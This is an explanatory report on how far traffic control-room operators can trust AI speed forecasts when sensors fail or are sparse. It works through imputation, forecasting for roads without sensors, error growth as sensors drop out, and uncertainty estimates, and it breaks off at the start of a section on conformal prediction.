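# Showing traffic operators how far to trust an AI forecast and the data behind it

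## From road sensor to speed sign: where a forecast can lose its basis in data

Road authorities manage traffic, usually from control rooms, by monitoring it and influencing it through electronic signs, signals, patrols and messages to drivers. Cameras show staff some parts of the network directly. For the rest, staff depend on software that takes readings from sensors and vehicles, fills the gaps and estimates how fast traffic is moving on each stretch of road. In some places the software also forecasts later speeds. On some motorways it automatically uses its estimates to change the speed limit shown on electronic signs, known as a variable speed limit.

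The software returns a speed for every stretch of road, including those with no working sensor. A figure of 70 km/h may be based on forty cars that crossed a sensor in the last minute, or it may be estimated from two sensors a kilometre away. Unless the display shows which, neither an operator nor a program that sets speed limits can tell the difference.

### What a control room does, and what happens without its approval

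*Decision Support in Dynamic Traffic Management* (Hoogendoorn, De Schutter and Schuurman, 2003) divides the traffic operator's work into five tasks: checking that the equipment works, watching the network and diagnosing its problems, choosing and starting countermeasures, monitoring their effect, and informing colleagues elsewhere. In the Dutch control centres it describes, traffic lights and ramp meters (signals that hold vehicles back on a slip road) ran semi-autonomously on local data, and operators coordinated them. The paper contributed to BOSS, a system meant to give operators a one-hour-ahead forecast of what each combination of measures would do. Its developers expected it to go live at the end of 2003. Motor1's *New tech for UK motorways to keep driver information up to date* describes a later, more ambitious project, a planned machine-learning model of England's main roads that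 would predict conditions up to 24 hours ahead.

*Operational technology*, a strategy to 2035 from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, lists about 350 control-room operators in ten centres, 10,500 electronic signs, 8,750 traffic monitoring sites and 6.3 million settings a month, presumably of signs and signals. That is 18,000 settings a month for each operator, too many for people to approve one by one, whatever the exact split between manual and automatic settings.

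Under the 2020 *Policy for using variable signs and signals (VSS)* from Highways England (now National Highways), operators close lanes manually and choose the speed limits and warning texts for accidents, ice or an animal on the road. MIDAS (Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling) changes speed limits without an operator's decision. It monitors speed, flow and the gaps between vehicles, and when it detects slow or standing traffic, it lowers the limit upstream of the queue to 60 mph and then to 40 mph. These limits are mandatory on smart motorways, which have the most electronic control, and advisory elsewhere.

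The argument for leaving people out of this step is old. Standards for Highways' *TD 45/94* (1994), the design standard for MIDAS, described the system as faster and more accurate than manual operation could be. Operators still supervise the process once it is under way, and they can disable the system. Under the policy, they should consider doing so when an incident has gone on long enough for a 40 mph sign to be pointless.

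Under one of the manual rules, when a member of the public reports an accident and nobody has verified it, the operator sets a limit of at most 60 mph, with a text that begins "REPORT OF". The rule calls for a weaker response because there is less evidence, and drivers can see from the sign that the accident is only a report.

### The chain from sensor to sign

A forecast starts with measurements from fixed detectors, which are sensors in or beside the road, such as radars or induction loops (coils of wire under the surface that respond to vehicles above them). *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data* (Treiber, Kesting and Wilson, 2009) describes the usual arrangement, in which loops count vehicles, estimate their lengths and speeds, and send the control centre one aggregate value per minute. When few vehicles pass, that value is based on only a few observations.

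Even a "measured" speed can involve a fair amount of calculation. In *Structure of the Transition Zone Behind Freeway Queues*, Muñoz and Daganzo (2000) studied Interstate 880 in California using 1993 data on vehicle counts and occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle was over the detector. They calculated speeds by multiplying the ratio of flow to occupancy by a constant, chosen so that speeds in light traffic matched those seen on a much later field trip. They say this was good enough for their purposes.

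Probe data are speeds and positions reported by phones and vehicles on the road. They cover places that have no detectors, but only a small share of vehicles report, and a reporting vehicle may be driving quite differently from those around it. Even a few probes can help, though. Treiber and colleagues simulated 2,750 vehicles on 12 km of road, and adding data from ten of them to data from four fixed detectors clearly improved the estimate of traffic conditions. The detectors were better at locating the stationary front of the jam, while the probes were better at resolving stop-and-go waves.

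The next step is cleaning the data, because detectors fail in several ways. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues, 2026) lists lost communication, missing samples, constant readings and abnormally high ones, and notes that some outages appear as zeros in research data sets. These zeros are ambiguous because an empty road also produces a flow of zero, and a standing queue produces a speed of zero.

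Treiber and colleagues show what happens when such values get through. On the morning of 6 August 2001, every detector on a section of the A5 motorway near Frankfurt failed for twenty minutes. The system was frozen for the first ten minutes and recorded a speed of zero for the next ten. Their reconstruction method turned these values into a smooth but entirely false traffic pattern. A pattern produced by missing or faulty data, or by the model itself, rather than by traffic is called an artefact. The detectors had also sent error bits that signalled the failure. When the researchers used these to exclude the twenty minutes of data, the same method filled the gap in a mostly natural way, with one smaller artefact near a bottleneck.

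Filling a missing measurement with a calculated value is called imputation. The simplest version draws a straight line between the neighbouring detectors. A more general one takes a weighted average of all nearby readings:

V(x, t) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp[−(|x − xᵢ|/σ + |t − tᵢ|/τ)]

Here vᵢ is a speed measured at place xᵢ and time tᵢ, and σ and τ set how quickly a reading loses weight with distance and with age. Dividing by the sum of the weights always gives a sensible-looking speed, even when the readings are few and far away.

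Treiber and colleagues improve on this by accounting for how disturbances move through traffic. In congested traffic, disturbances travel upstream, against the driving direction, at about 15 km/h. In free traffic they travel downstream at roughly the speed of the vehicles, and a value of 70 km/h works well in the formula. The method therefore combines related readings along each of these two directions, then blends the two results according to whether traffic appears congested. The team tested it on the M42 near Birmingham, which had a loop about every 100 metres. They withheld data from most of the loops and compared the reconstruction with what those loops had recorded. With loops 2.5 km apart, the method did about as well as ordinary smoothing did with loops 1 km apart. It could typically bridge gaps of up to 3 km or 30 minutes, though for gaps in space the result depended strongly on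 where the nearest bottleneck was.

Imputed speeds can be accurate. *Traffic State Estimation in Congestion to Extend Applicability of DFOS* (2025) used a traffic simulation to fill in speeds that a fibre-optic sensing system had lost in dense traffic on Japan's Tomei Expressway. Although most of the speeds during congestion were missing, the average error was only 1.49 km/h larger than where the sensor had worked. But a user needs to know when imputation is safe, and cannot tell this from the imputed number alone.

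A forecasting model calculates the next picture of traffic from the completed one. The models that Hamad and colleagues tested take an hour of readings at five-minute intervals and predict the following hour. The team replaced the readings from a growing share of sensors with zeros, eventually all of them. The models kept producing forecasts throughout, even when no sensor supplied any traffic data. The models that were most accurate on complete data often degraded most sharply.

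The next step turns the estimate or forecast into a speed limit. It may use a fixed threshold, as in the queue warnings Treiber and colleagues mention, which a single detector triggers when speed and flow cross set values. It may also search for the limits that give the shortest total travel time, or apply a learned policy, a rule that a program has worked out through training, like the one that sets limits on Interstate 24 in Nashville. He, Laval and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* that most research in their field treats traffic estimation and prediction as the foundation of control. The limit that appears on the sign is a round number, and in England it is one of five, from 20 to 60 mph. Some commercial speed feeds label a value as measured or not, but the label helps only if every later step passes it on.

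### Data support and prediction confidence

Data support is how much relevant, recent, measured input data lies behind an estimate for a particular place and time. Prediction confidence is the system's own assessment of how likely that estimate is to be right, or how wide its error range is. This assessment is also a model output, so it can be wrong like any other.

A model can be confident in a forecast that has no current data behind it. For example, a detector may fail on a stretch of road where traffic has flowed smoothly for years. A model trained on those years may well still forecast 105 km/h, give or take 5, because its training data contain hardly anything else. If a lorry has overturned there, the narrow range makes a wrong forecast look reliable. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that a model which is 95% confident in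 a wrong answer gives false assurance and may go unquestioned. The survey also includes a 2020 method designed to correct the overconfidence of a common type of neural network on inputs far from its training data.

The reverse case is a busy merge with a working loop detector every 100 metres, where speeds swing between 30 and 90 km/h within minutes. The data support is excellent, but the forecast still needs a wide range. *SIMBAD* (2026), a forecasting study, treats it as normal that the next hour can turn out differently even when current traffic closely resembles that of earlier days.

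Statisticians call the two sources of doubt aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the traffic itself and from noise in the observations, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and in principle more data reduces it. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) classes uncertainty as epistemic when sensors are so sparse that several different traffic patterns fit the same readings.

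Epistemic uncertainty is only roughly the inverse of data support. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the model and its inputs. For instance, some of the scatter at the merge might become predictable if the model received lane-by-lane data. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) traces a trained model's epistemic uncertainty to two causes, noisy data and locally scarce data. An operator who sees only that epistemic uncertainty is high therefore does not know whether to send a technician.

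A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ranges that should contain the true speed 90% of the time, about 90% of the true speeds should fall inside them. The share that does is called the coverage. Calibration and coverage are both averages, so they can hide poor results on roads with little data. Suppose the system makes 900 estimates on well-equipped roads, with 95% coverage, and 100 in a data-sparse region (a stretch with few or no working sensors or reporting vehicles), with 45% coverage. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 true speeds fall inside their ranges, which matches the stated 90%, even though more than half of the true speeds in the data-sparse region fall outside theirs.

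Estimates in the sparse region often involve extrapolation too, which means estimating for a place, time or condition outside what the data cover, such as beyond the last detector or in the first snow since the model was trained. Every forecast extrapolates in time. Treiber and colleagues explain how their own method would fail at this. It would forecast stop-and-go waves very well, because these keep moving upstream. But the front of a jam at a bottleneck often stays in place, and the method would wrongly predict that it moves upstream at 15 km/h like the waves.

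### A dead detector at the tail of a queue

Detectors stand at km 0, km 1 and km 2 of a motorway, and traffic drives from km 0 towards km 2. The detector at km 0 reads 110 km/h. The one at km 2 reads 30 km/h, so a queue has reached it. The detector at km 1 has failed, and linear imputation replaces its missing reading with the average of the other two, (110 + 30) / 2 = 70 km/h.

If the tail of the queue is sharp, probably nobody at km 1 is driving at 70 km/h. Either the queue has reached that point and vehicles there are doing 30, or it has not and they are doing 110. The imputed value is off by 40 km/h in both cases. The more elaborate method of Treiber and colleagues would hardly help, because it shifts readings in time, and readings that have been steady for a while are the same after the shift.

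The loss of a detector lowers the total weight in the weighted average, but this doesn't show in the result. With detectors 1 km apart, σ is usually set to half a kilometre. In the estimate for km 1, a live reading from km 1 then has a weight of 1, and readings taken at the same moment at km 0 and km 2 have weights of about 0.14 each. When the detector at km 1 fails, the total weight drops from 1.27 to 0.27. The formula then divides by that total, and the operator's screen shows 70 in the same type and colour as a measured 70.

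The tail of a queue can be sharp or gradual. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* describes wide moving jams as bounded by two fronts at which speed changes considerably. On Interstate 880, Muñoz and Daganzo found a more gradual transition, in which drivers slowed from about 100 to 25 km/h over roughly 1.1 km. This transition zone moved upstream at about 3.5 km/h. In the example, a similar zone would lie entirely between km 0 and km 2 for about 15 minutes, and only during that time could the sensors show free traffic at km 0 and a full queue at km 2. If drivers brake steadily, the true speed at km 1 falls from about 105 to about 45 km/h in those 15 minutes. The imputed speed stays at 70 km/h throughout, so it is correct only at the moment the true speed passes 70.

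Suppose a control rule posts a limit of 70 km/h at km 1. If the tail lies upstream of km 1, the limit is far too high for drivers who are about to meet vehicles doing 30 km/h. This is a missed warning, meaning that the system took no measure when one was needed, or took one that was too weak or too late. If the tail lies downstream, the limit slows free traffic, which is an action without cause. Rees (2002), in *Accuracy of data from MIDAS outstations*, identified much the same two errors in the English system, where inaccurate data could set signals unnecessarily or too late.

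These errors can also have causes other than bad data. In a field test on 14 km of the Dutch A12, described by He and colleagues, an algorithm lowered speed limits to dissolve isolated stop-and-go waves. In about half of its activations, the jam was of another type. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling jams apart in practice, partly because local data do not contain all the information needed.

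A missed warning can lead to a collision at the back of the queue, whereas an unnecessary action delays drivers only a little each time. But those delays recur, and Highways England acknowledges in its policy that inappropriate signs add to drivers' frustration. Posting a low limit whenever a detector fails would warn drivers of the queue at km 1, but it would also slow traffic on every free-flowing road with a broken loop.

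## Forecasting traffic on roads that have no sensors

The failed detector at km 1 had a working detector a kilometre away on either side, but many roads have no detectors that close. *Choosing Models for Network-Wide Freeway Speed Nowcasting and Forecasting* (Tu, Li and Mirzaei, 2026) covers 4,127 freeway and tollway links around Dallas and Fort Worth. A link is a stretch of road in one direction, typically 0.4 miles long. Of these links, 643 have a radar detector, and about three quarters of the rest are more than a mile from the nearest one. The 561 tollway links have only one detector in total.

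Researchers use the term kriging, borrowed from geostatistics, for estimating traffic at a place without a sensor. *LINK* (2026), a paper on one such method, distinguishes kriging from ordinary forecasting, in which the model receives the road's recent traffic data. A road without a sensor has no such data, so the model has to transfer information from other roads, and how much they can supply varies from one road to the next. Forecasting for a road without a sensor adds the task of predicting future traffic.

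### How GenCast fills an empty region

*Generalising Traffic Forecasting to Regions without Traffic Observations* (Su, Sarvi and colleagues, 2025) presents GenCast, a model that forecasts speeds for a whole region without sensors that lies next to or inside a region with them. Such regions exist where an authority installs its sensors in stages. Forecasting for them is harder than for a single unmeasured road, where a model can use data from measured neighbours, because roads in the middle of a region without sensors have no measured neighbours.

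In each round of training, the software hides about half of the observed locations, in clusters, and GenCast forecasts their traffic from the rest. The software has the true values for the hidden locations, so training can correct the errors. The software gives each hidden location estimated values, links it to places that are nearby or have similar traffic over time, and passes information along these links. It treats a region without sensors in the same way, so GenCast's input for that region consists of estimated values from the start.

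Two further kinds of information are available with or without sensors. One is traffic physics. The Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model, a standard model from the 1950s, starts from the fact that vehicles neither appear nor vanish on a closed stretch of road:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρv)/∂x = 0

Here ρ is density (vehicles per kilometre), v is speed, x is place and t is time. Density times speed is flow, so density rises wherever more vehicles flow in than out. Traffic data sets often contain speeds but no densities. Su and colleagues get round this with a rule from 1935, by which speed falls in a straight line as density rises, from the free-flow speed v_f on an empty road to zero on a packed one:

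v = v_f (1 − ρ/ρ_max)

Solving this for ρ and inserting the result in the first equation leaves an equation in speed alone:

∂v/∂t + (2v − v_f) ∂v/∂x = 0

The term in brackets is the velocity at which a pattern of speeds travels along the road. If the free-flow speed is 110 km/h, a disturbance in traffic moving at 110 km/h travels downstream at 110 km/h, and one in traffic moving at 30 km/h travels at 2 × 30 − 110 = −50 km/h, or 50 km/h upstream. Both directions are right, but the upstream speed is much too high, since Treiber and colleagues put the actual speed at about 15 km/h. Slip roads also violate the assumption that no vehicles enter or leave the road.

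Training measures how far GenCast's forecast speeds violate the equation and adds a penalty, but does not force the forecasts to obey it. Measuring the violation requires the rate at which speed changes from place to place. GenCast represents each place as a long list of numbers, derived from either a text description of the location or a code for its coordinates, and the software calculates the rate of change with respect to those numbers instead of kilometres. The penalty therefore only loosely matches the physical law, though it seems to help, since removing it increased errors.

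The other source is weather data. GenCast receives the temperature, solar radiation, precipitation and surface run-off for the preceding 12 hours from a global data set with cells of 9 by 9 km. If rain has slowed traffic on roads with sensors, rain over the region without sensors can lower the forecast there too. But all roads in the same cell get the same weather data, and these data do not record breakdowns.

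GenCast also sorts locations into a few groups with similar traffic and reduces the influence of patterns specific to one place. Su and colleagues give the example of a traffic accident, which is a poor guide to traffic on other roads. Filtering out such patterns is a sensible way to lower the average error, but it also pushes GenCast's forecasts towards the traffic that is usual for that type of road in those conditions, and operators look at the map largely to find exceptions.

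### Errors in the region without sensors

Su and colleagues tested GenCast on four sets of speed data from Californian highways and one from central Melbourne. They split the locations on each map in half, either horizontally or vertically, and treated one half as having no sensors. The models used two hours of readings from the observed half to forecast the next two hours in the other. For each data set, the researchers averaged the results over four such splits. They compared GenCast with four kriging models (GE-GAN, IGNNK, INCREASE and KITS) and with STSM, their own earlier model for regions without sensors.

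The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the forecast errors) for the best competitor and for the better of GenCast's two variants. The Californian figures are in mph.

| Data set | Sensors | Best competitor | GenCast | GenCast's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS07 | 400 | 5.11 | 5.07 | 0.20 |
| PEMS08 | 400 | 4.86 | 4.73 | 0.15 |
| PEMS-Bay | 325 | 5.27 | 5.14 | 0.23 |
| METR-LA | 207 | 8.91 | 8.79 | 0.09 |
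| Melbourne | 182 | 7.31 | 7.08 | 0.06 |

GenCast performed best on every data set, by 0.7% to 3.1%. The paper also reports a 125.6% improvement in R², but this was in Melbourne, where R² rose from 0.027 to 0.061.

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the average of the true speeds. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the constant scores 0. So at best, GenCast removes less than a quarter of the constant's squared error, and in Melbourne it removes about 6%. But nobody could use that constant in practice, because the average speed of an unmeasured region is unknown. Some competitors did far worse than GenCast. IGNNK, for example, scored below zero on four of the five data sets.

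*SIMBAD* reports errors on PEMS-Bay and METR-LA with the sensors available. One hour ahead, the mean error was 1.84 mph for its own model on PEMS-Bay and 3.34 mph for the best model on METR-LA. GenCast's errors are more than two and a half times as large. The comparison is rough because GenCast's figures average over two hours of forecasts and the test periods differ. Su and colleagues also interpolated gaps in the sensor records before testing, so some of the "true" speeds in their test are imputed.

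### How errors grow as sensors drop out

GenCast deals with roads that never had a sensor, while Hamad and colleagues studied what happens when a model trained on complete data loses sensors once it is in use. They tested four models. DCRNN and D2STGNN pass information between sensors along a graph. Trafformer uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, and Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, a newer type. Five of the six researchers had also developed Mamba4Traffic.

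The data came from two Californian data sets, PEMS04 with 307 sensors and PEMS08 with 170. This PEMS08 covers two months of 2016 and is not the data set of the same name in GenCast's tests. Each sensor reports flow, speed and occupancy. For each share of lost sensors, the researchers selected sensors at random three times and set all their readings to zero for the whole test period, without retraining the models.

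To compare errors in flow, speed and occupancy, the researchers expressed each error in standard deviations of that quantity, which measure how much it normally varies. The table shows the average of the three errors on PEMS04. Its last two columns give the share of lost sensors at which each model crossed the researchers' limit for a usable forecast.

| Model | 0% lost | 10% lost | 20% lost | 50% lost | 100% lost | Limit crossed, PEMS04 | Limit crossed, PEMS08 |
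|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN | 0.16 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 4% | 11% |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.72 | 11% | 16% |
| DCRNN | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1.82 | 6% | 9% |
| Trafformer | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 4% | 12% |

D2STGNN had the lowest error on both data sets when every sensor worked, but the highest on PEMS04 once one sensor in ten was lost. Its error averaged 4.8 times its full-data value on PEMS04 and 2.4 times on PEMS08 over sensor losses of up to 35%, with more weight given to small losses because they are the most common. Trafformer was the least accurate model with full data, but its error rose the least, to 1.8 times its full-data value on PEMS04 and 1.5 times on PEMS08.

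Hamad and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness trade off, but four models are weak evidence for this. Mamba4Traffic hardly fits the pattern, since it came a close second with full data and first with 10% of the data missing on both datasets. The ratios also make Trafformer look more robust than it is, because an error that starts large has less room to grow in proportion.

Speed forecasts worsened most in five of the eight combinations of model and data set. On PEMS04, for instance, Mamba4Traffic's error averaged 2.9 times its full-data value for speed, 1.6 times for flow and 1.3 times for occupancy. The exceptions included Trafformer, whose forecasts worsened most for flow, and D2STGNN on PEMS04, whose occupancy error grew sixfold.

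The zeros probably explain much of this. Average speed on PEMS04 is 63 mph with a standard deviation of 8, so a speed of zero is almost eight standard deviations below average, whereas a flow of zero is only 1.3 below because roads do empty at night. For speed, the experiment therefore withheld the real readings and also fed the models false readings of stopped traffic, at places where the lowest recorded speed was 3 mph. On PEMS04 with 20% of sensors lost, D2STGNN's average error was 1.35 standard deviations, while always forecasting the long-run average would have given an error of about 1 or less. Hamad and colleagues leave other ways of filling the gaps, such as using the last valid reading or the mean, to later work. Their growth rates therefore apply to systems that let zeros through, as the one on the A5 did, and a system that marks missing readings as missing might do much better.

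### When a forecast stops being usable

Hamad and colleagues base the limit in the table on a 2008 guide to measuring the performance of road operations. They take 10% from it as the largest error that traffic management can usually accept for speed and throughput. They convert 10% of the average speed, flow and occupancy into standard deviations and take the mean of the three results. For PEMS04 the results are 0.77 for speed, 0.13 for flow and 0.11 for occupancy, so the limit is about 0.33. For PEMS08 the limit is 0.42.

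This averaging makes the limit hard to interpret. Speed varies little around a high average, so 10% of average speed is a generous allowance and accounts for most of the total. The allowance for occupancy is strict, and the published figures imply that every model exceeded it on both data sets when all sensors were working. A model can therefore count as usable even if its occupancy forecasts fail the rule on which the limit is based.

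Even so, the crossing points of 4 to 16% are low enough to matter. Hamad and colleagues cite a US federal rule that real-time traffic information must be available at least 90% of the time, which they interpret to mean that up to 10% of sensors may be lost in normal operation. Tu and colleagues examined detector records from Dallas–Fort Worth for 13 weekdays in September 2022 and found that 89% of the links with detectors reported in a typical hour. In the worst tenth of hours, the share was 71% or lower, and during one system-wide outage it was 5%. Such an outage also cuts off data from whole corridors at once, which removing sensors at random does not reproduce.

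### What the map shows when data run out

Tu and colleagues marked missing readings as missing and hid up to 40% of the detectors at random during training. They also had historical probe data for every link, so their models started from the usual speed of each link at each hour and estimated only the day's deviation from it. Their simplest method with live data shows what happens to that deviation away from the detectors:

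estimate = usual speed + Σ wᵢaᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 0.1), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the current deviation at detector i and dᵢ is that detector's distance in miles along the road. The formula is a weighted average like the one for imputation, except for the 0.1 in the denominator, which moves the estimate toward the usual speed when the weights are small.

Suppose that traffic usually moves at 60 mph at this hour and the only detector nearby shows 40, a deviation of −20. One mile away, the weight is 0.37 and the estimate is 44 mph. At two miles, the weight is 0.02 and the estimate is 57 mph. At three miles, the estimate is 60 mph, whatever the actual speed. The display shows the jam giving way to free-flowing traffic, but the free-flow speed is a historical average.

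More elaborate models behaved similarly. The historical average, which uses no live data, had a root-mean-square error (a measure that gives large misses extra weight) of 5.24 mph on links without detectors. The simple formula reduced this to 4.48, and the best neural networks, which received interpolated detector readings as an extra input, reduced it to 4.26. Almost all of the improvement was within about 3 miles of a detector. Four networks that had to learn from the data which detectors matter for which links stayed close to the historical average, at 5.06 to 5.10. In its original configuration, one of them returned the same prediction for every link. These results are based on hourly averages and four test days. The "detector" readings were probe speeds taken at the detector sites, so actual detectors may well do worse.

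IGNNK, which did badly in GenCast's tests, was among the best models here, with an error of 4.31 mph even without the interpolated readings. This is probably because Tu and colleagues supplied it with each link's own history. GenCast has no history for the region without sensors, so it has to infer even a road's usual speed from other roads.

A model can also repeat old patterns when its sensors are working. *SIMBAD* shows days on which traffic differed from both the previous day and the previous week. LHMformer, a competing model that uses a full day of history, forecast an evening peak about as high as the previous day's. The SIMBAD model also repeated old morning peaks when the researchers switched off its filter for unsuitable history.

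Such output looks plausible because it is real traffic from other days. The rush hour comes at the right time, the usual bottlenecks are slow and speeds change smoothly from link to link. The map agrees with the experience of an operator who knows the network well, because both draw on the same past traffic. The false picture from the A5 contained a pattern that someone might have questioned, but a forecast of ordinary traffic looks normal even when an overturned lorry has just blocked the road.

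### What the average error hides from an operator

Hamad and colleagues average their errors over all sensors, including those that still work. On PEMS08, losing 10% of sensors raised Mamba4Traffic's average error from 0.164 to 0.316, well below the limit of 0.42. If the forecasts for the other 90% had stayed as good as before, the error at the lost sensors would be (0.316 − 0.9 × 0.164) / 0.1, or about 1.7, ten times the normal value. Forecasts for the neighbouring sensors probably got somewhat worse too, so the figure for the lost sensors may be lower. The model could still count as usable across the network while its forecasts were useless on the roads where the operator has no other information.

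Averages over time have a similar effect, because traffic is normal most of the time. In Dallas–Fort Worth, the historical average differed from the true speed on links without detectors by only 2.8 mph on average. The 10% rule allows an error of 6.3 mph on PEMS04. A list of usual speeds might therefore pass as a usable forecast, even though it could never show an unexpected queue.

A low error also does not mean that a road has good data. In forecasts for the next hour, the best networks had slightly larger errors on links with detectors (about 5.1 mph) than on links without (about 4.9 mph). Agencies place detectors first on the busiest corridors, where speeds are harder to forecast. The historical average also had larger errors on links with detectors (6.1 mph) than on links without (5.2 mph). An operator who ranked roads by past forecast error could therefore trust roads without detectors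 more than roads with them.

As tested, neither GenCast nor the four models in the sparsity analysis indicate how reliable the forecast is for each road. GenCast gives one speed per location and time step, in the same form whether the road has sensors or is deep inside the region without them. It also calculates how firmly each location belongs to its group, but training rewards firm assignments everywhere, so this would be a poor guide to how much data supports a forecast. The usability limit from Hamad and colleagues could trigger a warning for the whole system, for example when more than a tenth of sensors are not reporting. The limit would need a separate calculation for each model and network, and it would not identify which roads have doubtful forecasts.

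Tu and colleagues come closer, though for another purpose. For every link and hour, they calculate log(1 + Σ wᵢ), summing only over detectors that are currently reporting, to measure how much detector data supports the interpolated value. The measure is close to zero on a link far from any working detector, and it falls when a nearby detector fails. It is simple and takes almost no computation. They use it as an input to their networks, which output only speeds.

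## Models that estimate their own error where data are thin

The measure that Tu and colleagues calculate falls when a detector fails, but it does not show how wrong the displayed speed may be. Some models therefore output an error range with each estimate. On a road with few sensors, the range is useful only if it widens enough when data are missing. Few studies test this, and most report only average coverage across all roads, which can hide failures where data are sparse.

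### Error ranges learned from simulated traffic

*ON-Traffic* (Rap and Das, 2025) estimates traffic density along a single road from the reports of a few moving vehicles. Its model, a neural network, also needs the density at the downstream end of the road, where there is a traffic light, for the past two minutes and the next eight. It calculates the density at every point of the road over the same ten minutes. The network accepts any number of vehicle reports from any positions and learns in training how much weight to give each one.

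For every point the network outputs two numbers: a density ρ̂ and a standard deviation σ, which states how large the error in ρ̂ typically is. The simulation supplies the true density ρ for training, but nobody can supply a true σ. Training therefore uses a penalty that involves both outputs:

penalty = (ρ̂ − ρ)² / σ² + log(2πσ²)

The first term grows when errors are large compared with the σ the network outputs, and the second grows with σ. Suppose the network is typically off by 10 vehicles per kilometre in some kind of situation. Leaving out the constant 2π, the penalty is 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 for a σ of 5, 1 + 4.6 = 5.6 for a σ of 10, and 0.25 + 6.0 = 6.2 for a σ of 20. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the typical error, so the network learns to output a large σ in situations where it made large errors during training.

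The model then converts density into speed with a learned curve, and multiplies σ by the curve's slope to get the speed error. On a real motorway, speed hardly changes with density when traffic is light, so the curve is nearly flat there and the stated speed error is small, however uncertain the density is. A model that wrongly shows light traffic where there is a queue could therefore report a high speed with a narrow range, which could cause problems when setting speed limits.

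Rap and Das tested the model only in simulation, on two roads. The first was 5 km long, and its traffic followed the standard flow equation that GenCast also uses. It had about 40 vehicles per kilometre, each with a 3% chance of being a reporting vehicle, or about six reporting vehicles in total. The second was 1 km long and was simulated in SUMO, a program that models individual drivers. The reporting vehicles measured their own speed and also the traffic density around them, which an ordinary phone cannot measure.

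The ranges followed the errors fairly well. If errors follow a normal distribution, 68% of true values should lie within one σ of the estimate and 95% within two. The observed shares were close to these figures on both roads, and differed mainly because small ranges were a little too wide. In one test scenario, σ averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (an empty road) to 1 (a full one), and peaked at 0.30 for a point nearly five minutes ahead.

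To imitate failing sensors, the researchers also deleted vehicle reports at random. The error hardly grew until more than 30% of the reports were gone. They published only the error from this test, so readers cannot tell whether σ rose as reports disappeared. It may well have, because the number of reports also varied during training and the network could have learned that fewer reports mean larger errors. Random deletion is a mild test because it seldom removes all the reports from a whole stretch of road.

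The coverage figures are also averages over all points and scenarios. *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation* (Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues, 2025), which uses a separate network to output σ, reports the same kind of average. On a benchmark of road occupancy, the true values stayed within two σ of the forecast about 95% of the time, but this figure does not show which roads the other 5% came from.

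### An ensemble for each street in Manhattan

Another way to estimate error is to keep many estimates of the same quantity, called an ensemble, and see how much they differ. *Harnessing Floating Car Data, Traffic Camera Observations, and Network Flow Analysis* (Kosikova, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic volumes on 2,394 street segments in Manhattan. Its data are counts from nine street cameras and about a million trips by vehicles that report to INRIX, a traffic-data company that employs one of the four researchers.

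The trips in the data make up less than 5% of traffic on average, and the share varies a lot between districts and times of day, so each road segment needs its own correction factor to scale trips up to total traffic. If the data contain 10 trips on a segment in 15 minutes and a camera counts 200 vehicles, the factor is 20. Most segments have no camera, so their factors are unknown, and the software keeps an ensemble of candidate factors for each one.

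When a camera count arrives, the software compares it with the counts that the candidates imply. It then moves the candidates closer to the factor implied by the camera count and closer to each other. It also makes smaller changes on connected segments, depending on how much traffic flows between them and the camera. These changes shrink with each further segment and stop after three. Between counts, the software adds random changes to the candidates, so they drift apart on segments that receive no corrections.

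The spread of the candidates gives a confidence for each segment:

confidence = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

If the candidates average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the confidence is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. With a standard deviation of 20, it is 0.5. The software uses this confidence to weight the average of a segment's own candidates against the median for the whole network. A segment with an average factor of 30 and a confidence of 0.5, in a network with a median of 20, gets a factor of 25. A street for which the cameras provide no information gets a factor close to the network median.

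Kosikova and colleagues calibrated the factors with five cameras and tested them on the other four. Confidence fell with distance from the calibration cameras. On ordinary streets, most counts from the test cameras lay within the 95% ranges. On a freeway segment with no direct traffic connection to the calibration cameras, the errors were larger, but the ranges also widened towards the end of the forecast, as a control room would want. However, the evidence is a few plotted weeks at four locations, and the paper doesn't report what share of counts fell within the ranges. The reported R² of 0.80 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it pools streets that carry about 150 vehicles every 15 minutes with a freeway that carries about 900. Part of the variation that the model explains is therefore the difference between a street and a freeway.

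In the full published formula, the software takes the larger of the new confidence and the previous one, so the value could never fall, even after a camera had been out of service for a week. Elsewhere the researchers describe confidence as decaying when no observations arrive, but the formula does not include this step. Anyone who wanted to use the score as a live reliability flag would first have to establish whether it decays.

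The models in an ensemble can also agree too closely, which makes the ranges based on their disagreement too narrow. *CONTINA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 ways of calculating ranges meant to contain the true taxi and shared-bike demand in New York and Chicago 90% of the time. One was the bootstrap, which trains several models on resampled versions of the same data and uses their disagreement to set the range. Its ranges contained the true demand only 23% to 47% of the time, depending on the city, service and month. Models trained on nearly the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement leaves out the random variation in demand itself.

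### Conformal prediction: a range from past errors

Conformal prediction does not ask the model how uncertain it is. It takes the errors that the model made on data kept out of training, called the calibration errors, and uses them to set the width of the range. Vashishtha (2026), in *OmniST*, gives the usual formula:

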